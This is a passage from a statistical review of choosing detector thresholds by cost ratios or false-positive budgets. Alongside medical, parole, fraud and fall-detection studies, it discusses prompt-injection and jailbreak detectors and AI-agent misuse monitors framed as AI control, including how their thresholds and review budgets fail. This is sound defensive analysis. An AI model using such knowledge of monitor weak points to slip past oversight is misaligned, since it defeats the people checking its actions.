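Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, measured the variation in bowel cancer screening. They asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two CT scans. The standard scan caught 85% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of people without cancer. The enhanced scan caught 95% of cancers, or one more for every 5,000 people screened, but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The number of extra false alarms varied between questions, up to 4,250. The largest number a person would accept in return for one more detected cancer estimates their *r*.

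| | Median for patients | Median for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false alarms accepted per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Extra false alarms accepted per extra polyp found | 22 | 6 |

Patients accepted three to four times as many false alarms as professionals did. Both groups accepted roughly 200 times as many false alarms to find a cancer as to find a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous.

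Answers also varied within each group. The middle half of the professionals gave answers between 750 and 2,250 for cancer. Among patients, the middle half started at 2,750 and extended beyond the top of the scale, because 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis wouldn't give up the extra detection under any of the trade-offs offered, so the study could establish only a minimum for them.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When people accepted the highest number of false alarms, the program showed them extra slides about the potential harms. About a third of those who had at first refused to trade for cancer then agreed to. It's hard to say which answer reflected their real preference.

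Anyone who would really accept a ratio of 4,250 should also want to skip the scan and send everyone straight for a colonoscopy, assuming that a colonoscopy finds every cancer. In 5,000 people, 10 of them with cancer, the standard scan misses 1.5 cancers on average and spares about 4,740 people an unnecessary colonoscopy. That is about 3,160 unnecessary colonoscopies avoided for each cancer missed, which is below 4,250. Some patients may want to skip the scan, but others may have been expressing how much they fear cancer, without meaning the number as an exchange rate.

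Boone and colleagues ask whose weights an evaluation should use but do not settle the question. Clinicians understand the tests best, but the public undergoes and pays for them.

### A ratio supplied by probation officials

Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for asking officials directly. In *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, he argues that forecasters who never mention costs still assume, through their choice of methods, that both errors are equally bad. If one error is worse, the forecasts can be badly misleading.

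He applied this in Philadelphia, where the probation and parole department wanted to know which of the people it supervised were likely to commit murder. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe several conversations with the department's officials. The officials thought it very costly to overlook a future killer. False positives troubled them less, because the people wrongly flagged would get closer supervision and more services, which might be a good idea anyway. When pushed for a number, the officials agreed that a miss was about 10 times as costly as a false positive.

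This ratio had a large effect on the forecasts. In the 30,000 cases used to build the model, 322 people faced a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years. Logistic regression, a conventional statistical model, flagged two people and was right about one of them. The researchers then used random forests, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, and adjusted the mix of cases in the training samples until false positives outnumbered misses by roughly 10 to 1. On 33,190 new cases, this model flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 later faced a charge. It missed another 198 who were charged, so it caught 43% of those charged. Berk and colleagues report that ratios between 7 and 12 didn't change the results enough for the officials to express misgivings.

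The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest* compares the random forest's 43% with less than 1% for logistic regression and concludes that machine learning was better at finding high-risk people. But the two methods also treated the costs of errors differently. Logistic regression flagged only people with a predicted probability of killing above 50%, while the random forest took the 10 to 1 cost ratio into account.

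Paul Seed, a medical researcher, raised this objection in *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a letter to the journal that had published the study. He points out that any model that produces probabilities can use a cost ratio. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and a fair test would also apply it to a well-built logistic regression. He adds that he can't point to any case where someone has used the approach in practice.

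Seed's more serious criticism is that Berk and colleagues confused a ratio of costs with a ratio of errors. A model that produces ten false positives for every miss isn't necessarily the right one when a miss is ten times as costly. On the new cases, the model made 2,193 false positives and 198 misses. If each miss counts as ten false positives, the total cost is 4,173, whereas flagging nobody would have cost only 3,450. (Seed gives 3,480, because his letter counts 348 people charged and the published table has 345.) Only 6.3% of the people flagged were charged, which is below the 9.1% needed to justify flagging at that ratio. The forecasts do better than flagging nobody only when the cost ratio is above about 15. At a ratio of 100, they would cut the total cost by more than a third.

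Seed suggests that the officials' ratio may have been too low, and their reaction to the results supports him. The forecasts for the first 30,000 cases had about 13 false positives for each correct one, yet Berk and colleagues write that the department and others involved found them very promising. Someone who believed that a miss was only 10 times as bad as a false positive should have been disappointed. The officials' stated ratio seems to have differed from their actual preferences, even though the researchers had asked carefully and the officials knew the work well.

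The two sides also defined a false positive differently. Seed describes it as imprisoning someone unnecessarily, but the department meant extra supervision. This soon mattered because Philadelphia's judges asked for the forecasts to help with bail decisions, where a false positive might keep a person in jail. The officials had not had jail in mind when they gave the ratio of 10 to 1.

Publicity may also distort the ratio. The Pennsylvania Gazette's article on the Philadelphia work describes a case in which the system underestimated how dangerous a man was and four people died. It notes that such cases can push officials towards more false positives. People who stay in prison unnecessarily rarely make the news, so officials under this pressure may give a ratio that reflects their own risk of being criticized.

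### Ratios that researchers assumed

Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, assumes a cost ratio for fraud detection, although it should be one of the easier fields in which to estimate one, because the amount of a stolen payment is known. The study uses a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. Biao calls this "an explicit experimental assumption" that represents the greater cost of undetected fraud, and says banks should replace it with their own estimates. He gives no reason for choosing 50 in particular. The dataset lists the amount of each transaction, so he could have roughly estimated the loss from each missed fraud, as in Elkan's credit card example.

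His procedure is otherwise careful. He trained a model on 60% of the data, tried every possible threshold on another 20%, and applied the one with the lowest total cost to the remaining 20%. It caught 76 of 99 frauds and raised 31 false alarms, for a total cost of 1,181. Its total cost was 684 on the set used to choose it, which was nearly the same size.

The chosen threshold was a score of 0.9991, although Elkan's formula gives a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, at this cost ratio. The two differ partly because Biao trained the model as if fraud were as common as honest payment. But even after Elkan's correction for prevalence, a score of 0.9991 corresponds to a probability of about 67%, so the scores are far from calibrated. Biao warns against reading them as probabilities. An operator who set the score threshold at 0.02 would have flagged far more transactions than the cost ratio justified.

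A chemical-safety evaluation from 2025, *Exposing Critical Safety Failures*, penalizes misses five times as heavily as false alarms. It tests four versions of Meta's LLaMA language models and three older methods on five biochemical datasets, and finds that models with over 90% accuracy can do badly on its weighted score because they miss hazardous compounds. The general point doesn't depend on the exact weight, since any sizable penalty for misses would give a low score to a model that rarely flags anything. But the weight could change the ranking of two closely matched models, and the abstract gives no reason for choosing 5 instead of 2 or 50.

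At a ratio of 5, the threshold is 16.7%, so an operator would pass a compound with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Few people would knowingly accept that if the danger were serious. The ratio shows that misses matter more than false alarms, but it is a poor estimate of how much more.

### A developer who refused to choose a ratio

Many evaluations of AI safety detectors state no ratio, and developers rarely explain why. One exception is the decision log of a 2026 project to build a prompt-injection detector. The project had a single developer and no peer review, so the log illustrates the argument but can't show how widely others accept it.

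In *Headline metrics, operating-point pinpoints, and statistical apparatus* (2026), the developer rejects cost-weighted thresholds as "false precision" because the project has no real cost ratio from a deployment, and the developer "refuses to fabricate one". The example given of a rejected ratio is 10, written as the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss. Taken literally, this makes a false positive ten times as bad as a miss, so *r* is 0.1 and the detector should flag only inputs with at least a 91% chance of being attacks. If the developer meant the reverse, which would be more usual for a security tool, the threshold is 9%.

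The project instead reports recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The developer included 0.1% because harm from excessive blocking shows up most clearly there, and 5% to cover more lenient services. Alongside the figures, the developer discusses at least three kinds of deployment. The first is an AI agent that uses tools, where a miss could be catastrophic. The second is a chat model, where the main cost is annoying users. The third is a logging system that has to sort a large volume of traffic. Readers are supposed to find the case most like their own and choose an operating point. The developer admits that this is harder to write than an analysis with a single cost ratio.

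A companion entry, *Dual-policy threshold characterization at symmetric 1% cost weights* (2026), adds a limit on misses. Its "two anchor budgets along the ROC curve" are one threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% of harmless text and another that keeps misses to 1% of attacks. Despite the title, equal percentages don't mean equal costs. In the made-up detector's traffic, 1% of harmless prompts is 9,990 a day, while 1% of harmful prompts is 10.

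The developer chose 1% for mostly practical reasons. It matches a figure the project already reports, it follows an earlier paper on prompt injection, and using the same number twice avoids having to justify two different ones. These are sensible reasons for a reporting convention, but they don't establish what level of false alarms a service should accept. The developer refused to invent a ratio, but the round number it adopted instead is no more clearly connected to the actual stakes.

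It is fair to criticize a single invented cost ratio as falsely precise. That criticism applies less to a range of ratios, which the entry doesn't consider as an alternative.

### Why safety costs are hard to estimate

The harm from a miss in AI safety can vary by orders of magnitude. One missed injection might make a chatbot talk like a pirate, and another might send a company's mailbox to a stranger. The average harm depends heavily on the rare bad cases. Suppose that most missed attacks are as bad as 10 false alarms, but one in 1,000 is as bad as a million. The average miss is then as bad as about 1,010 false alarms. If the bad case happens once in 10,000 misses instead, the average falls to about 110. An operator who knows how bad each outcome is could still be wrong about *r* by a factor of nine by misjudging how often the bad case happens.

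Medical researchers partly solve this problem by asking about each condition separately. Boone and colleagues got ratios for cancer and polyps that differed by a factor of about 200, too large a difference for an average to be useful. A detector that scores each kind of harm separately, like OpenAI's moderation service, can also have a separate threshold for each. This doesn't help when severity varies widely within one category, or when the detector produces only one score.

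The worst outcomes also have no record from which to estimate their frequency. The hypothetical heart drug had trial results, and Philadelphia had hundreds of charges to count, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a missed request for help with a weapon leads to an attack. Tehabsim and colleagues' check of the labels suggests that even the share of successful jailbreaks that lead to any real harm is uncertain. This is a strong objection to calculating a ratio for catastrophic misuse, but a much weaker one for ordinary harms. For example, a company whose email assistant sometimes obeys planted instructions can investigate a sample of incidents and add up what they cost.

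In AI safety, the two errors often fall on different people. A patient who chooses a cancer test may suffer either an unnecessary colonoscopy or a missed cancer, and so has a personal reason to weigh one against the other. A jailbreak filter wrongly refuses users, but the people it fails to protect may never have used the service. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of the harm from either error. Philadelphia's officials were in much the same position and still stated a ratio, but a ratio set this way includes a judgment about whose losses count, which more data can't settle.

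Finally, the cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does after a flag. Suppose a miss costs 100, wrongly blocking a prompt costs 1, and blocking a harmful prompt prevents all the harm. Then *r* is 100 and the threshold is about 1%. Now suppose a flag only sends the prompt to a reviewer, at a cost of 0.05, and the reviewer is in time to prevent half the harm on average. A catch then costs 50.05, which is 49.95 less than a miss. Dividing by 0.05 gives a ratio of 999, so the threshold falls to 0.1%, even though a miss does as much harm as before.

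An operator can estimate one cost ratio for each action. They also know which harms are possible on their service and can often put a limit on them. Researchers who publish results for others would have to guess all this for every reader.

### When a range is enough

Vickers and colleagues argue, in reply to the objection that the threshold probability is unknown, that nobody can use a model to make a decision if it predicts a 40% risk and nobody can say whether that is high or low. The same is true of safety detectors. An operator has to set a threshold to use one, and may as well consider which cost ratios would make that threshold a good choice. On this view, operators who don't know the precise costs should use a defensible range rather than ignore costs.

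A range of cost ratios is enough to choose a threshold if the same threshold is best throughout the range. The made-up detector's middle threshold is best only for ratios between 30 and 200, a span of a little under sevenfold. The difference between the typical patient and the typical professional in Boone and colleagues' study would cover about two-thirds of that span on a logarithmic scale, before allowing for disagreement within either group or uncertainty about prevalence.

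An operator may need only one end of the range. Someone who is sure that *r* is more than 200 can choose the loosest of the three thresholds without deciding whether *r* is 1,000 or 1,000,000. But this works only because the table stops at an FPR of 5%. If the operator could loosen the detector further, a high enough ratio would justify flagging everything, and the upper end of the range would matter again. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, review capacity or users' patience will often limit the FPR before any estimate of harm does.

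The comparison also has to include flagging nobody. In Philadelphia, with the published error counts, flagging nobody would have had a lower total cost than using the forecasts at a ratio of 7 (2,415 against 3,579) and at a ratio of 12 (4,140 against 4,569), even though the results seemed stable across that range. The counts would have changed somewhat if the researchers had rebuilt the model for each ratio. The officials had checked whether a different ratio would change the forecasts, but they also needed to check whether the forecasts were worth using at any of those ratios.

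## Experiments that vary the assumed cost ratio

In Philadelphia, changing the ratio from 7 to 12 made little difference to the forecasts. Researchers in other fields have run similar checks, called sensitivity analyses, over wider ranges. They keep the model and data fixed, assume several values of *r*, and see how the best choice and its errors change.

### Fall alarms at four cost ratios

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested detectors for a lower-back sensor that raises an alarm when the wearer falls. They used 145 recordings from 41 people. Each recording is 20 minutes long and has one real fall near the middle. They developed the detectors on 124 falls by 32 people and kept the other 21 falls for a final test.

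A detector scores overlapping stretches of the signal, with a new stretch starting every second. The system raises an alarm when the highest score covering a given moment exceeds the threshold, and it merges alarms less than a minute apart. To choose the threshold τ, the researchers maximized a gain function:

g(τ) = −(FP(τ) + *r* × FN(τ))

FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of missed falls, so the gain is the negative of the total cost. The experiment tested 100 evenly spaced thresholds at each ratio using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the people and scores it on the rest. Each cell in the table gives the selected threshold, the share of falls caught and the number of false alarms per hour.

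| *r* | Catch22 | ExtraTrees | QUANT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40; 59.5%; 0.70 | 0.34; 77.6%; 0.82 | 0.44; 78.4%; 0.48 | 0.82; 54.0%; 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.33; 67.5%; 1.06 | 0.28; 83.1%; 1.17 | 0.36; 84.3%; 0.68 | 0.27; 68.8%; 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.20; 78.2%; 2.47 | 0.18; 91.9%; 1.64 | 0.28; 87.5%; 1.09 | 0.08; 75.6%; 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.14; 88.1%; 3.60 | 0.18; 91.9%; 1.64 | 0.19; 89.1%; 1.68 | 0.03; 79.4%; 3.41 |

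A fifth model, MiniRocket, gave only yes-or-no answers in its standard form, so changing the ratio could not affect it.

At a ratio of 10, Catch22 and QUANT caught nearly the same share of falls, but Catch22 raised more than twice as many false alarms. QUANT also had the lower total cost at the other three ratios, so choosing it over Catch22 doesn't require knowing *r*. The choice between QUANT and ExtraTrees does depend on *r*. The recordings contain three falls per hour, so at a ratio of 2 the hourly cost, in units of one false alarm, is about 1.6 for QUANT and 2.2 for ExtraTrees. At a ratio of 10, it is about 5.0 for QUANT and 4.1 for ExtraTrees. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because at that ratio the two differ by only three or four falls caught out of 124. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives the general rule that one classifier is unconditionally better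 than another only if it dominates over the whole range of conditions.

For an operator who has already chosen QUANT, the exact cost ratio matters less than the spread of thresholds suggests. Whichever of the four ratios is correct, the threshold selected for a ratio of 2 has a cost at most about 11% above the lowest among QUANT's four thresholds. The threshold selected for a ratio of 10 is riskier, because if the true ratio is 1, its cost is 78% higher than that of the threshold selected for 1.

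Some of the improvement over the usual threshold of 0.5 did not come from assuming unequal costs. At 0.5, ExtraTrees detected 53.6% of falls. Choosing the threshold from data raised this to 77.6% even at a cost ratio of 1, which treats both kinds of error as equally costly.

### Why a threshold can stay the same

ExtraTrees has the same threshold at ratios of 5 and 10. Moving a detector's threshold changes its results only when the threshold passes the score of a test example, so a limited test set gives a limited number of operating points. Each point's cost is a straight line when plotted against *r*, as on a cost curve, and the same point has the lowest cost until another line crosses below it. For example, if the next looser threshold would catch one more fall and add 12 false alarms, moving to it lowers the total cost only when *r* exceeds 12.

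Some operating points don't have the lowest cost at any cost ratio. *Technical Note* (2011), a paper on plotting ROC curves in terms of cost, gives an example of an ROC curve with seven straight segments whose convex hull, or outer boundary, has only five. The curve has eight corner points, counting both ends, and only the six that are also corners of the hull can have the lowest cost.

The fall detection results are coarse partly because the researchers tried only 100 thresholds and each round of cross-validation included only about 25 falls. ExtraTrees also averages the outputs of a fixed number of decision trees, which limits the values its score can take. With more recordings, the plateau between cost ratios of 5 and 10 might break into smaller steps. An operator can use a plateau to choose among the thresholds tested, but a plateau found on 25 falls is weak evidence that no threshold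 in between would be better.

### A conclusion that held from 0.1 to 10

*Strength Is Not Value* (Wan and Han, 2026) studied rules for finding errors in databases. A rule might be that records with the same zip code should have the same city, and a program then flags any record whose city differs from that of most records with its zip code. Researchers commonly rank such rules by how closely the data follow them. Wan and Han asked whether the top-ranked rule is also the best at finding errors. They planted errors in three datasets (Adult, Hospital and Claims) and compared the total cost of the top-ranked rule with that of the best available rule.

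The comparison was repeated at seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 10. On Hospital and Claims, all three ranking methods always picked the same rule as each other, and they never picked the lowest-cost rule at any ratio. On Adult, two of the methods never picked the lowest-cost rule, and the third picked it in 51.67% of runs at every ratio.

The result is so stable because the rules differ greatly in quality. In most Hospital runs, the top-ranked rule grouped records by provider number and measure code, a combination that no two records share. Each group therefore held a single record with nothing to compare it to, so the rule flagged nothing and missed every error. The best rule caught every error and raised no false alarms in most Hospital runs. Its total cost in those runs was zero at any cost ratio, so testing a wider range of ratios would have given the same result.

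Wan and Han were choosing among rules. Choosing between two thresholds on the same score is usually harder for an operator, because one threshold is seldom better than the other on both kinds of error.

### Wikipedia vandalism and the calculated threshold

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (Belani, 2009) shows that a threshold calculated from costs can differ from the one that works best. Belani trained a classifier on edits by anonymous users. He had two million edits and counted 43% of them as vandalism because a later edit had restored an earlier version of the article. He thought that wrongly flagging a good edit was worse than missing a bad one, so he set the cost of a miss at 1 and varied the cost of a false positive from 1 to 50, which means *r* ranged from 1 down to 1/50.

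For each cost, he calculated the threshold from Elkan's formula and also searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost on a validation set. The search consistently gave a higher threshold than the formula. At a false positive cost of 4, the difference was small (0.808 against 0.8). On separate test data, the threshold of 0.808 caught 41% of the vandalism and flagged 5% of the good edits. The total cost was 36.7 per 100 edits, compared with 43.4 for flagging nothing.

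Above a false positive cost of 30, the best threshold was 1, so the classifier flagged nothing. The formula gives about 0.97 at a cost of 30, and an operator who followed it would have kept flagging edits at a net loss. The two thresholds would have agreed if the scores had been perfectly calibrated. Belani calibrated the scores on the same edits he had used to train the model, which may have left the highest scores overconfident. The labels could also have contributed. Vandalism would count as a good edit if nobody reverted it in the way he looked for, and this would make the top scores look less reliable.

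His sweep therefore found a limit that the formula alone would not have shown. Someone sure that a false positive is more than 30 times as bad as a miss should leave this classifier off, and doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

### An average saving of 49%

The best numerical case for cost weighting comes from cybersecurity. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, compared it with the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it takes no account of what each error costs. They proposed a replacement:

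C_score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + *r* × (1 − recall)

The first term is the number of false alarms per harmful input, and the second is the cost ratio times the share of harmful inputs missed. C_score is therefore the usual total cost divided by the number of harmful inputs.

The experiments used a classifier trained on each of five datasets (two of network intrusions, one of card fraud, one of phishing addresses and a private one of software vulnerabilities), with thresholds chosen for cost ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10. Compared with F1, cost weighting reduced C_score by an average of 49% across the ratios of 0.1 and 10. The mean reduction was about 65% at a ratio of 0.1, 33% at 10 and only 6% at 1, so the larger reductions came from treating false alarms as worse than misses, the reverse of the usual worry in AI safety. The largest reduction, 86%, was for the vulnerability data at a ratio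 of 0.1, where the share of positive cases the classifier caught fell from 64% to 23%. The paper's text assigns the 86% to a ratio of 10, but its table gives 21% there.

The comparison favours cost weighting by design. Marwah and colleagues chose each threshold to minimize C_score on validation data, then used C_score to compare it with the F1 threshold, and they describe no separate test set. The saving couldn't be negative, because the search could have picked the F1 threshold. The 49% measures how much an operator loses by using F1 if the assumed ratio is correct and new data resemble the validation set. It isn't evidence that the ratio is correct, and Marwah and colleagues say that their three ratios may not correspond to practical uses.

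Their published precision and recall figures are enough to calculate the effect of assuming the wrong cost ratio. The table compares the cost of the threshold chosen for a ratio of 10 with that of the F1 threshold, both when the true ratio is 10 and when it is 1.

| Dataset | Change in cost if *r* is 10 | Change in cost if *r* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion (UNSW-NB15) | −53% | +50% |
| Card fraud | −10% | +13% |
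| Network intrusion (KDD Cup 99) | −48% | about +85% |
| Phishing | −32% | +218% |
| Software vulnerabilities | −21% | +145% |

On all five datasets, an operator who overestimated the cost ratio tenfold would have done better to ignore costs and use F1. Underestimating it can be just as serious. On the vulnerability data, if the true ratio is 10, the threshold chosen for a ratio of 1 leads to a 79% higher cost than the F1 threshold. Cost weighting is much more useful to someone who roughly knows the ratio than to someone who picks a plausible number.

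The fall study provides a little evidence on whether the savings would hold on new data. Aderinola and colleagues applied the thresholds selected for a ratio of 2 to the nine people they had held back. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, QUANT's total cost dropped from 12 to 8 and Catch22's from 17 to 15, while the costs for ExtraTrees and ResNet stayed at 14 and 27. A saving was no longer guaranteed, though these figures are rough because they are based on 21 falls.

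### What a sweep can replace

A sweep can replace a precise estimate of *r* if the same option has the lowest cost at every ratio tested. If the best option changes, the researcher can publish the ratio at which it does. Readers then only have to decide whether their own ratio is above or below that figure, which is easier than giving an exact value.

Someone still has to choose the range of ratios. None of these studies tested a ratio above 10, and an operator worried about dangerous misuse may think 100 or 1,000 is more realistic. A threshold that is stable from 5 to 10 may be a poor choice at 500.

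A sweep over *r* also keeps prevalence fixed at its level in the test data. With three falls per hour, moving QUANT's threshold from the one for a ratio of 2 to the one for a ratio of 10 adds about seven false alarms for each extra fall caught. For someone who falls once in 1,000 hours of wearing the sensor, the same change would add about 21,000 false alarms per extra fall caught, assuming the same hourly rate of false alarms. Aderinola and colleagues warn that their false alarm rates may not represent ordinary life.

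*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, found the same problem at prevalences closer to those of real traffic. When the mix changed from 90 harmless inputs per 10 attacks to 999 per attack, the precision of its better fine-tuned detector fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, which means about 13 false alarms for each attack caught. An operator with a cost ratio of 10 would therefore be right to use the detector at that threshold on the first mix, but would do better to switch it off on the second.

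Changing the cost ratio also cannot make up for a detector that gives harmless inputs the wrong scores. The detectors in *PIDS-Bench* ranked attacks above ordinary harmless text almost perfectly, but they also gave high scores to harmless text about security. Even choosing thresholds using the correct labels for that text did not resolve the trade-off between missing attacks and flagging harmless text. An operator could use a sweep to find which of those thresholds was best at each ratio, but would need a different detector to separate the harmless security text from the attacks.

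## Theory: setting thresholds by a false positive budget

An operator who can't estimate even a range for the cost ratio can still decide how many false alarms to accept. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to the cameras of self-driving cars in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*. They start from the usual total cost, but cap the share of one kind of error instead because the costs of the two errors vary between applications, which makes them "challenging to define". Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives a similar reason for capping an error rate in disease screening, where nobody can put an exact cost on anxiety or pain.

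### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The problem is to find the detector with the highest TPR whose FPR stays within a budget α:

maximize TPR subject to FPR ≤ α

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied this problem for hypothesis tests in 1928 and 1933. In a test, a false alarm means rejecting a true hypothesis. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes a long-standing convention of keeping the probability of this error at or below a set level, usually 5%.

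The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a rule with the highest TPR possible within the FPR budget. The rule ranks each kind of input by its likelihood ratio, which is its share of the harmful inputs divided by its share of the harmless ones. It flags the kinds in order, from the highest ratio down, until the budget runs out. If only part of the last kind fits, the rule flags a random fraction of it.

The made-up detector's three thresholds divide its scores into four bands:

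| Score band | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Second | 30% | 0.9% | 33 |
| Third | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| Lowest | 10% | 95% | 0.1 |

With a budget of 1%, the operator should flag the top two bands, for a TPR of 70%. Passing some prompts from the second band in order to flag some from the third would lower the TPR, because each 0.1 points of FPR moved this way would lose 3.3 points of TPR and gain only 0.5. With a budget of 2%, the operator could also flag a random quarter of the third band, which would raise the TPR to 75%.

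The lemma assumes that the likelihood ratios are known, but a detector's scores only approximate them. If higher scores always go with higher ratios, a threshold is the best rule that uses that score alone, though another detector may still be better. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) note in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that likelihood ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many features. Their method therefore sets a threshold on an existing classifier's scores, and they don't claim that it finds the best possible classifier.

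Statisticians who use the rule usually cap the error they fear most. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) aims to limit the probability of the more severe error, and Tong and colleagues cap missed cancers and missed warnings of mass killings. Safety researchers usually cap false alarms, although many of them would call a miss worse. One practical reason is that harmful examples are scarce. In Tong and colleagues' data on mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 records came just before a mass killing. If half of those 60 are used to set the threshold, no choice of threshold can give 90% confidence that the miss rate is below about 7%. Harmless prompts are plentiful, and the people who write them aren't trying to evade the detector. An FPR budget is therefore easier to check, but it doesn't limit misses, so a detector can meet it exactly and still catch almost nothing.

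### From harmless scores to a threshold

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect harmless inputs that resemble real traffic and that nobody used to train the detector. These are the threshold-setting data.
2. Score them and place the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. For a 1% budget, this is the score that 99% of the harmless inputs do not exceed.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. On separate data, measure the TPR and the realised FPR, which is the share of new harmless inputs that the detector flags.

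An evaluator with several anchor budgets repeats this for each one. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) gives the classical form of the second step. With *m* harmless scores and a budget of α, the threshold is the score ranked *m*(1 − α) from the bottom, with the rank rounded up. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a 1% budget, this is the 9,900th lowest score, which leaves 100 prompts above it.

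Using the same examples to train the detector and to set the threshold tends to make the threshold too lenient. Huang shows that when a classifier adds up weighted features, and its weights and threshold come from the same data, the capped error rate exceeds its limit on average, because the weights are fitted partly to chance patterns in those examples.

Measuring the FPR on the threshold-setting data would hide this problem, since the measured rate matches the budget by construction. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents use, and set each threshold to give a 1% FPR on the same harmless outputs used in the test. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of a jailbreak and injection detector, picks the threshold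 with the fewest misses among those with an FPR below 0.1% on validation data, then tests it on other data. It describes the 0.1% as a selection criterion, not a rate that the detector is guaranteed to achieve.

Even when the data are separate, a threshold set at the plain sample quantile exceeds the false positive budget about half the time, because the 99th percentile of a sample is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 harmless cases each and set a threshold for a 5% FPR on each dataset. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true FPR within 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

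Their remedy is to use a somewhat higher score as the threshold. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* harmless scores, the probability that the true FPR exceeds α is at most:

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ

This sum is the chance that at least *k* of the *n* scores fall below the true (1 − α) quantile. The operator chooses the smallest *k* that keeps the sum at or below an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% budget, the plain quantile leaves 10 prompts above the threshold, and the stricter one leaves 4. With 10,000 prompts, the numbers are 100 and 83, so the stricter threshold reduces TPR less when the sample is large.

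Huang distinguishes between keeping to the false positive limit on average and keeping to it with high probability. Keeping to it on average may be enough for comparing detectors, but an operator who has promised customers a limit needs to keep to it with high probability. Huang adds that no learned classifier that converges on the ideal one can guarantee staying within the limit with a finite sample.

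### Why the rule needs no costs, prevalence or probabilities

The threshold depends only on the order of the harmless scores. The calculation doesn't use the cost of a miss or the prevalence of harmful cases, because all the data used to set the threshold are harmless.

The scores don't have to be probabilities either. If a developer doubled every score, the quantile would double too and the detector would flag the same inputs. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) makes this point about choosing which of a language model's answers a person should check. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choices, so calibration isn't necessary when the number of checks is fixed. An overconfident detector can therefore work well with a budget if it ranks inputs correctly, even though it would mislead an operator who used Elkan's formula.

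The operator needs examples of attacks only to measure the TPR, not to set the threshold. If attackers invent a new technique, the TPR may fall, but the FPR at that threshold stays the same on the same harmless traffic.

The operator does have to know which inputs are harmless, but real traffic isn't labeled. Treating all of it as harmless sets the threshold too high. If the made-up detector's operator set the threshold to flag the top 1% of all prompts, the 10,000 flagged prompts would include nearly 700 attacks, and the FPR would be about 0.93% instead of 1%. The error is proportionally larger for a budget of 0.1%, because attacks make up more than a quarter of the top 1,000 scores.

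### Where budgets come from

The most concrete source of a budget is the number of flags staff can review. In Gulati and Wunder's method, if reviewers can check *M* answers, the system sends them the *M* answers it scores as least reliable.

A limit on reviews differs from an FPR budget because it covers correct flags as well as false alarms. The difference is small when attacks are rare. But if an attack campaign raises harmful prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, the made-up detector's middle threshold produces about 9,900 false alarms and 7,000 catches. Staff who can read 11,000 flags a day can't keep up, so the operator has to tighten the threshold. The cost calculation can give a looser threshold in the same situation, because it treats every flag as acted on.

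*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the false positive rate (FPR) as an auditing budget. It reports the true positive rate of programs that monitor AI agents at an FPR below 10%. This follows research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely when it might be working against its users. The paper avoids the F1 score because F1 depends on prevalence, and misuse is much more common in the benchmark than in real use. A 10% budget can be reasonable if a flag leads to a quick check, but it would be far too high if every flag stopped the agent.

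When a flag interrupts the user, the operator can base the budget on how often users will tolerate interruptions. A person who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly refused about every 5 days at an FPR of 1%, and every 50 days at 0.1%. For agents, the operator has to decide whether the budget applies to each step or to each task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a detector has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a harmless task, an FPR of 5% per step gives an FPR of 40% per task. At 1% per step, it would be almost 10% per task. In Liu's tests, the detector Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 3.1% of the tasks because each task had three or four outputs on average.

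Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues add that the budget could also be based on safety regulations or the money available for further checks. Other budgets come from earlier papers. Tehabsim and colleagues chose 5% so that readers could compare their results with previous work on jailbreak detectors, and added 1% as a stricter setting. Comparability is a good reason to report results at 5%, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether a 5% false positive rate is acceptable.

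### The 1% convention

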